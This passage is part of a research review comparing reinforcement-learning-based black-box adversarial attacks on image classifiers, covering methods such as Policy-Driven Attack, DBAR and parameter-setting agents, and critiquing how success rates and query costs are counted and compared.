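A randomly initialised network proposes nearly random directions, which often receive no reward. Yan and colleagues therefore first attacked a set of images with a simpler policy that has no network and learns only a mean direction b for each image. They used 5,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 50,000 for ImageNet. They then trained the network to imitate the directions this policy found, while also training h to classify the images. This pre-training is supervised, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the network during each attack.

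The table gives the average L2 distortion in untargeted attacks on 1,000 other images. The first CIFAR-10 network is standard, and the second had adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial images correctly.

| Network | Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | Boundary Attack | 9.27 | 7.97 | 3.64 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 3.04 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
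| | Policy-Driven Attack | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Boundary Attack | 10.67 | 10.22 | 9.06 | 2.38 |
| | HopSkipJump | 7.98 | 4.35 | 2.52 | 1.79 |
| | Policy-Driven Attack | 2.64 | 2.37 | 1.93 | 1.57 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 65.81 | 60.62 | 39.36 | 4.88 |
| | HopSkipJump | 36.59 | 14.30 | 4.85 | 1.48 |
| | Policy-Driven Attack | 12.00 | 6.75 | 4.09 | 1.48 |

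Policy-Driven Attack had a large lead at 100 queries, which mostly disappeared by 5,000 on the standard CIFAR-10 network and by 25,000 on ImageNet. Sign-OPT, a successor to Opt-attack, started far behind, with a distortion of 5.11 after 100 queries on the standard CIFAR-10 network, but reached 0.19 by 25,000. In targeted attacks on that network, HopSkipJump overtook Policy-Driven Attack by 5,000 queries, with a distortion of 0.40 against 0.68.

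Policy-Driven Attack's early lead is less useful on ImageNet than it looks. Its median distortion was still 5.55 after 1,000 queries, so it would have succeeded on fewer than half the images under the usual L2 budget of 5. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) focuses on such small query limits and reports success rates about five times those of the attacks it compares against, especially at 100 and 250 queries.

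Most of Policy-Driven Attack's lead over HopSkipJump comes from pre-training. One round of the attack takes at least 25 queries for scoring and perhaps 20 for its two binary searches, so 100 queries allow the policy only one or two updates. When Yan and colleagues varied the amount of pre-training on MNIST, the average distortion after 100 queries was 9.05 with no pre-training, 3.03 with 50 images, 2.29 with 500 and 2.20 with 5,000. HopSkipJump reached 7.27 and the simple policy without a network reached 7.31, so reinforcement learning from scratch on each image gave no clear advantage over HopSkipJump. No experiment used a pre-trained network with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much the updates during an attack contribute.

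The comparison leaves out the queries used for pre-training, on the assumption that the attacker has many images to attack. The simple policy tried 500 directions in each round, so even one round per image would take 2.5 million queries for 5,000 images and 25 million for ImageNet's 50,000. The searches presumably took many rounds. Pre-training on only 50 MNIST images lowers the minimum to 25,000 queries and keeps 88% of the improvement at 100 queries.

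An attacker can avoid these queries by pre-training on a different network, but the lead then ends much sooner. Yan and colleagues attacked the standard CIFAR-10 network with a policy pre-trained on a smaller one. After 100 queries the distortion was 2.06, lower than HopSkipJump's 3.04, but by 500 queries HopSkipJump was ahead, at 1.05 against 1.30. They suggest using such a policy to find starting points for other attacks. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) instead uses surrogate models at every step, combining guesses based on them with random directions to estimate the gradient.

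### DBAR

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, do not follow the boundary. Their attack, DBAR, learns a normal distribution of complete perturbations, with a mean and a spread for every value in the image. Each proposal η is a one-step episode with the reward

r = +1/‖η‖∞ if the label is wrong, −1/‖η‖∞ if it is right

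The agent therefore gets a higher reward by shrinking perturbations that succeed and enlarging those that fail. It learns with a version of PPO whose critic estimates the average reward.

When the label stays the same, the reward varies only with the size of the perturbation, which the attacker knows without a query. From a run of failures, the agent can learn to make larger changes, but not which values to change. DBAR avoids this problem by starting with a spread of 0.5, half the full brightness range, so that many early proposals fool the classifier. To reach an L∞ norm of 0.04, it then has to shrink the spread to about 0.011 or less, because the largest random change among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is typically about 3.7 times the spread. Random noise that small rarely fools a classifier, so by then success depends mostly on the mean.

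The reward also favours small perturbations over reliable ones. If proposals of size s succeed with probability p, the average reward is

E[r] = (2p − 1)/s

Suppose 95% of proposals succeed at a size of 0.10, 75% at 0.05 and 65% at 0.04. The average rewards are 9, 10 and 7.5, so the agent learns to choose the middle size even though a quarter of its proposals fail there. That failure rate is harmless when the attacker can keep trying and needs only one success per image, but it is a drawback for a trained policy that gets a single attempt.

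Huang and colleagues tested the per-image version on two networks and four collections of photographs, with 1,000 correctly classified images from each. Attacks were untargeted, with an L∞ budget of 0.04 and up to 20,000 queries. On the smaller network, ResNet20, DBAR succeeded on 96% to 100% of images and HopSkipJump on 95% to 100%. The larger network, VGG11, separated the attacks more clearly:

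| Dataset | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | DBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 78% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63% | 80% | 84% |
| STL-10 | 59% | 90% | 78% |
| Caltech-101 | 51% | 80% | 82% |

DBAR did slightly better than HopSkipJump on three datasets and clearly worse on STL-10. Huang and colleagues think it had trouble finding a first success there, which happens when the initial spread is too small for the dataset. In separate tests on time series, they raised the spread to 80 to avoid this. The attack therefore depends on the initial spread, which the attacker has to choose before knowing how far away the boundary is. The paper gives no average query counts, so it is unclear whether DBAR is faster than its rivals when it succeeds.

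DBAR's perturbations worked better than its rivals' on networks other than the one attacked. Those made against VGG11 fooled ResNet20 on 36% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% for each rival, and on 45% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 14% or less. DBAR's perturbations made against ResNet20 fooled VGG11 on 13% and 24% of images, respectively. One likely reason for DBAR's advantage is that boundary-following attacks stop at one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may be slightly different. DBAR's perturbations have to survive random noise, so they should push images further into the wrong region. They may also have been larger, since the comparison does not hold distortion equal.

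A second version of DBAR trains one policy on many images and then attacks without any queries. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded about 50% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. As the formula predicts, its success rate then declined slightly as the agent earned more reward by shrinking its perturbations. Krone and colleagues' objection to a separate training phase applies only to this version, because the other searches each image separately.

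### An agent that sets the parameters

An agent can also choose only an existing attack's settings and let the attack produce the perturbation. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues took this approach in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), where they argue that learning to modify an image directly can be intractable. Four years earlier, the same first author's AutoAttacker had tried to do so by choosing 784 pixel changes at a time.

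A PPO agent controlled two label-only attacks. BAGS, a descendant of the Boundary Attack, steps sideways at a constant distance from the original image and then steps towards it. It favours smooth noise patterns and the areas where the starting image differs most from the original. The agent chooses only four numbers at a time for BAGS, which are the sizes of the two steps and the strengths of the two preferences. For HopSkipJump, it chooses three, which are the size of the test steps, their number and the length of the jump that follows.

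The agent's state for BAGS is eight numbers that summarise progress, such as the queries used, the current distance and how often the attack has recently improved. One of the rewards that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tried is

r = (1 − √(d′/D))² − (1 − √(d/D))²

where D is the starting distance, d is the distance before the agent's action and d′ is the distance after it. Reducing the distance from D to a quarter of D earns 0.25 in total, and reducing it from there to a hundredth earns another 0.56. The square roots keep the reward sensitive late in the attack, when the remaining improvements are small in absolute terms.

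The test of targeted attacks used 100 pairs of starting and original images held out from training. An attack succeeded if it brought the L2 distortion below 3 within 5,000 queries.

| Dataset | Attack | Settings | Success rate | Average L2 at 1,000 queries | At 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BAGS | Default | 5% | 8.27 | 7.26 |
| | BAGS | Agent | 100% | 1.26 | 0.49 |
| | HopSkipJump | Default | 100% | 3.42 | 0.41 |
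| | HopSkipJump | Agent | 100% | 3.14 | 0.39 |
| MNIST | BAGS | Default | 3% | 5.30 | 5.26 |
| | BAGS | Agent | 78% | 2.74 | 2.47 |
| | HopSkipJump | Default | 73% | 3.59 | 2.61 |
| | HopSkipJump | Agent | 74% | 3.61 | 2.60 |

The agent greatly improved the results of BAGS but barely changed those of HopSkipJump. Evidently, BAGS's default settings suited these tests badly, while HopSkipJump's were already close to the best. The experiments compare the agent only with default settings, so some or all of the gain might come from finding better constant values, which trying many combinations could also find. Comparing the agent with the best constant settings would show how much it gains by changing settings during an attack.

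Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also tested classifiers that try to detect signs of an attack and change their answers in response. Both attacks did much worse against these classifiers. Attacks that learned to adapt recovered part of their performance, but much less when the defence learned too.

### A small decision in a working search

All three methods start with perturbations large enough to fool the classifier, so they have successes to learn from right away. Policy-Driven Attack and the parameter-setting agent also rely mostly on a hand-designed search. Binary search keeps the image on the boundary, and the agent decides only where to step next or how large the steps should be. DBAR relies less on such a search because its agent chooses every value of the perturbation, and it had the most trouble finding a first success.

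Other researchers also give the agent a limited role. *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds reinforcement learning to an existing label-only attack and reports similar or better results with half as many queries. *RLGPA* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to plan the granularity of a label-only attack that changes few pixels.

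An agent's mistakes do less harm when its role is limited. A poor direction or step size wastes queries, but the attacker still has the best adversarial image found so far. AutoAttacker had no such image, so the whole attack failed when its agent proposed poor changes. But an agent with a limited role can add little to a search that already works well, as the results for HopSkipJump show.

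## How success rates are counted and compared

AutoAttacker succeeded on 6% of images and RIBA on 100%, but part of this gap comes from differences in how they were tested. AutoAttacker had to make the classifier predict a chosen digit within 100 queries, while RIBA could cause any wrong prediction and had up to 10,000 queries.

### What counts as a success

Mahmood and Rathbun reduce the rules to three possible conditions: the classifier must give a wrong label, the attack must use at most q queries, and the perturbation must have a norm of at most ε. Each study enforces some or all of these. The success rate is then

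success rate = images that meet every enforced condition / images classified correctly before the attack

On Inception-v3, Square Attack has a success rate of 92.2%, and ZO-ADMM, another score-based attack, has 100%. These figures don't show which attack is stronger, because the conditions differed. Square Attack had to stay within an L2 budget, while ZO-ADMM's rate counts any wrong label, however large the change to the image.

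They wrongly list Square Attack and PatchAttack as having no query limit, and they give ZO-ADMM's success rate as 100% in the text but 98% in a table. Comparing success rates also requires the values of q and ε, not just which conditions apply. AutoAttacker and RIBA, for example, both enforce all three conditions, but with very different limits. The table lists the rules used for some of the reinforcement learning results.

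| Attack | Images | Goal | Limit on the change | Limit on queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | MNIST | Targeted | L∞ 0.3 | 100 | 6% |
| RIBA | CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | L∞ 0.031 | 10,000 | 100% |
| DBAR (labels only) | CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | L∞ 0.04 | 20,000 | 84% (VGG11) |
| PatchAttack | ImageNet | Untargeted | Eight patches, 16% of the image | 10,000 | 99.6% (ResNet-50) |
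| RLAB | ImageNet | Untargeted | None | 3,500 steps, each with many queries | 100% (ResNet-50) |

The success rate also depends on which images are attacked. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images, including about 80 that the classifier already got wrong. In an untargeted test, those images could add up to 0.8 percentage points to the success rate. With a classifier that is only 75% accurate, an attack that did nothing would have a 25% success rate if counted this way.

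### The query limit

A success rate is one point on a curve that shows the share of images fooled within each number of queries. If an attack has a success rate of S and its successes take a median of m queries, it fooled S/2 of the images within m queries. On CIFAR-10, SimBA fooled 99.81% of images with a median of 116 queries, so a limit of 116 would have given a success rate of about 50%. On Inception-v3, it fooled 84.8% with a median of 1,021, so a limit of 1,021 would have given about 42%.

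This calculation cuts off a long run early, which can understate how well an attack would do if it were set up for that query limit from the start. For example, the random search of Croce and colleagues makes smaller changes as it runs, on a schedule that they rescale to the number of queries allowed.

AutoAttacker's 6% success rate after 100 steps can't be compared directly with GenAttack's 100%, because GenAttack used 996 queries on average. A fair comparison needs GenAttack's success rate after 100 queries or AutoAttacker's after about 1,000, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report neither rate.

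Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found a similar problem with transfer attacks, which prepare adversarial images on the attacker's own networks before submitting them to the target. Researchers usually run targeted transfer attacks for about 40 steps. One such attack, MIDI-FGSM, succeeded on fewer than 20% of images at that point but on nearly 80% after more steps. Suya, Suri and colleagues recommend running such attacks until the success rate levels off. When every step uses a query, publishing the whole success-rate curve is more useful, as Krone and colleagues did for RIBA and Square Attack.

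### The cost of a success

Most studies average queries over successful attacks only. An attack can then lower its average by giving up sooner, because it drops the images that take longest. Counting each failure at the full limit B corrects this. If successes take m queries on average, the number of queries per success is

C = [S·m + (1 − S)·B] / S

For AutoAttacker's 6% run, the formula gives (0.06 × 19 + 0.94 × 100) / 0.06, or about 1,586. The table shows the values for other results.

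| Attack | Success rate | Queries per successful attack | Query limit | Queries per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker, targeted, ε = 0.3 | 6% | 19 | 100 | 1,586 |
| AutoAttacker, targeted, ε = 0.4 | 44% | 11 | 100 | 138 |
| AutoAttacker, untargeted, ε = 0.4 | 73.4% | 55 | 100 | 91 |
| GenAttack, targeted, ε = 0.3 | 100% | 996 | – | 996 |
| SimBA on Inception-v3 | 84.8% | 1,567 | 10,000 | 3,359 |

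Comparing the number of adversarial images produced per query removes AutoAttacker's apparent advantage of 19 queries to GenAttack's 996, but also most of the apparent weakness of its 6% success rate. The 6% run produced about 600 adversarial images from roughly 950,000 queries. At 996 queries per image, GenAttack would have produced about 955 from the same number of queries. GenAttack would therefore have been about 60% more productive for an attacker who only wanted some adversarial images and didn't mind which.

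The difference between the two attacks is much larger for an attacker who needs to alter one particular image. GenAttack succeeded on every image, while AutoAttacker probably succeeded on the easiest ones. Repeating AutoAttacker's attack until it succeeded would take 1,586 queries on average if every attempt had the same 6% chance, but the chance is probably lower for an image on which it has already failed.

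Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should also report computing time, because it can reverse a ranking based on queries. In a label-only test, BayesOpt, which builds a statistical model of the search space, succeeded on more images than RayS, a simpler attack, with the same small number of queries. But RayS succeeded on far more images in the same amount of time.

AutoAttacker looks worse by this measure. Its successful targeted attacks at ε = 0.3 took 18 seconds (0.005 hours) for 19 queries. If failures ran at the same speed, each success required about 25 minutes of computation. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues list GenAttack at about 7 seconds (0.002 hours). The times may come from different machines, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference.

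### Budgets, norms and targets

A smaller perturbation budget lowers the success rate of every method, partly because some images have no adversarial image within it. On the other images, a black-box attack needs a more accurate direction. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance r from the original image. A perturbation of length ε that has cosine c with the gradient moves the image a distance cε towards the boundary, so it succeeds if cε is at least r. Combining this with the earlier formula for estimating a gradient from n random samples in d dimensions gives

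n ≈ (d + 1) · r² / (ε² − r²)

For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and a boundary at a distance of 0.1, the attack needs about 88 samples with a budget of 0.6, 384 with 0.3 and 2,458 with 0.15. At a budget of 0.1, it would need a perfect estimate. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the same attack would succeed on this image at a budget of 0.3 and fail at 0.15.

The figures that Mahmood and Rathbun collected for Square Attack follow this pattern. On Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, which allows an L2 length of up to about 26, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of images with 197 queries on average. With an L2 budget of 5, it succeeded on 92.2% and took 1,100 queries on average. On ResNet-50, the success rate barely changed, from 100% to 99.3%, but the average number of queries rose from 73 to 616.

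Requiring a particular wrong class has a similar effect. P-RGF, Cheng and colleagues' method, which combines a substitute network's gradient with random samples, needed an average of 328 queries for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-34 and 5,498 for targeted ones. TREMBA, which also relies on a substitute network, needed 27 and 443. Both increases are about sixteenfold, so a query limit that is more than enough for an untargeted attack may stop most targeted ones. The factor may differ for AutoAttacker, because MNIST has only ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000. With a budget of 0.4 and 100 steps in both cases, AutoAttacker's success rate was 73.4% for untargeted attacks and 44% for targeted ones, although its exploration noise also differed between the two.

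### A classifier trained to resist

The classifier can also lower an attack's success rate. Krone and colleagues ran RIBA against WideResNet-82-8, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using the L∞ budget of 8/255 that the network was trained to withstand. RIBA fooled it on 18 of 100 correctly classified images, whereas it fooled the ordinary ResNet-18 on all 9,498 images. For comparison, the white-box attack FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient, succeeded on 13%, and PGD, a white-box attack that could take up to 10,000 steps, succeeded on 18%.

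An attack with full access to the gradient did no better than RIBA, so RIBA's low rate is not a sign of a weak search. AutoAttacker's 6%, however, may reflect a weak search. In Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' comparison, the white-box C&W attack succeeded on every image at the same budget of 0.3. That result probably comes from another network, but it suggests that most digits had an adversarial image within that budget.

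With only 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for RIBA's rate runs from about 12% to 27%. RIBA beat FGSM by only five images. Even if it succeeded on every image that FGSM did and five more, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. Krone and colleagues also did not run Square Attack on this network, so the result does not show whether reinforcement learning works better than random search against robust classifiers.

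The RIBA paper describes the network as one of the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under standard attacks, but does not quote its score. A RobustBench score has to be converted before it can be compared with a success rate, because it covers all test images, including those the network gets wrong without any attack. If a network's ordinary accuracy is A and its accuracy under attack is R, the equivalent success rate is 1 − R/A. For example, 90% ordinary accuracy and 70% accuracy under attack give a success rate of 22%. At the same ordinary accuracy, RIBA's interval corresponds to an accuracy under attack between 66% and 79%, which is too wide a range to tell whether RIBA is as thorough as the standard attacks.

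RIBA's successful attacks on the robust network took 1,117 queries on average, with a median of 414. Including the queries spent on failed attacks, RIBA used about 47,000 queries per success. A limit of 414 queries would have reduced its success rate to about 9%. With AutoAttacker's limit of 100, even RIBA would have had a single-digit success rate.

A black-box attack can have a higher success rate than a white-box attack. When allowed to change 24 pixels, the random search of Croce and colleagues raised the error rate of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 85.7%, compared with 68.7% for a white-box attack.

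### What the attacker knew beforehand

Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how detailed the target's answers are, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's other data. They found that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that had less access or information.

Suya and colleagues' main example is ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogate networks. In its creators' comparison with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could. They prepared adversarial images on the surrogates, submitted those first, and ran Square Attack only on the images that had not transferred.

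| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Yes | 100% | 117 |

A trained reinforcement learning policy poses the same problem, because it has learned from thousands of earlier queries and an ordinary random search has not. One remedy is to add those queries to the policy's total, as the break-even rule does. Another is to let the random search use the same number of training queries, for example to choose the sizes and positions of its squares. AutoAttacker needs no such adjustment, because it learned during the same attacks that were counted in its success rate. This puts it at a disadvantage against policies tested only after training.

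More detailed answers from the classifier don't always make an attack better either. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack for targeted attacks on a classifier that returns only the top class and its probability. The adapted attack succeeded on more than 30% of images within 100,000 queries, well ahead of the version of NES designed for this case. But a label-only attack, which ignored the probability, did better at most query limits. An attack that learns from probabilities should therefore also be compared with the best label-only attacks.

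### Tests by other researchers

Researchers who propose an attack usually run the rival attacks themselves, and they know their own method best, which can bias the comparison. An outside test avoids some of this bias. For example, Croce and colleagues compared PatchAttack, which uses reinforcement learning, with their own random search.

PatchAttack did much worse in Croce and colleagues' test than in Yang and colleagues' experiments. But Croce and colleagues limited it to one small patch, so their test does not refute the earlier results. Repeating the experiment with the original limits would check those results. The test was independent of PatchAttack's creators, but it was not neutral because Croce and colleagues had a rival method to promote.

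Attempts to test another group's attack can fail for practical reasons. When Suya and colleagues tried to run another published attack based on Bayesian optimisation, the code was extremely slow, the attack did not succeed, and its creators did not answer their questions. Mahmood and Rathbun compiled published figures without re-running the attacks, so they could not detect problems of this kind.

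### Controls for a fair test

A fair test gives every attack the same classifier, images, goal and feedback. It also needs enough images and more than one run. AutoAttacker's 10,000 images would put its 6% within about half a percentage point if the attacks were independent, but an agent that learns as it goes can do much better or worse with a different random start. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues give one figure per setting and no spread between runs. Five further controls would show how much of a success rate comes from reinforcement learning:

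- An untrained policy, with the same rule for accepting changes and the same query limit. Domico and colleagues' untrained agents showed that these alone can account for most of an attack's success.
- Noise alone, with the policy switched off. In a test of Square Attack on Inception-v3 by Suya and colleagues, the first query, which is random noise chosen without any feedback, already fooled the network on about 35% of images. AutoAttacker's noise pointed towards real examples of the target digit, so it needs this control more than most.
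- Equal distortion, measured with the same norm on the image that the classifier finally mislabels. When an attack has no fixed budget, like Domico and colleagues' Min Norm version, researchers can plot its success rate against distortion and read off the value at its rival's budget.
- Equal tuning, with the same number of trial runs for each attack, on a network that plays no part in the final test. RIBA's comparison with Square Attack on CIFAR-10 lacked this control.
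- A count of all queries, including those used in training, in scanning an image before each step and in failed attacks. Each image submitted to the classifier counts as one query, even when the attacker submits many in a batch.
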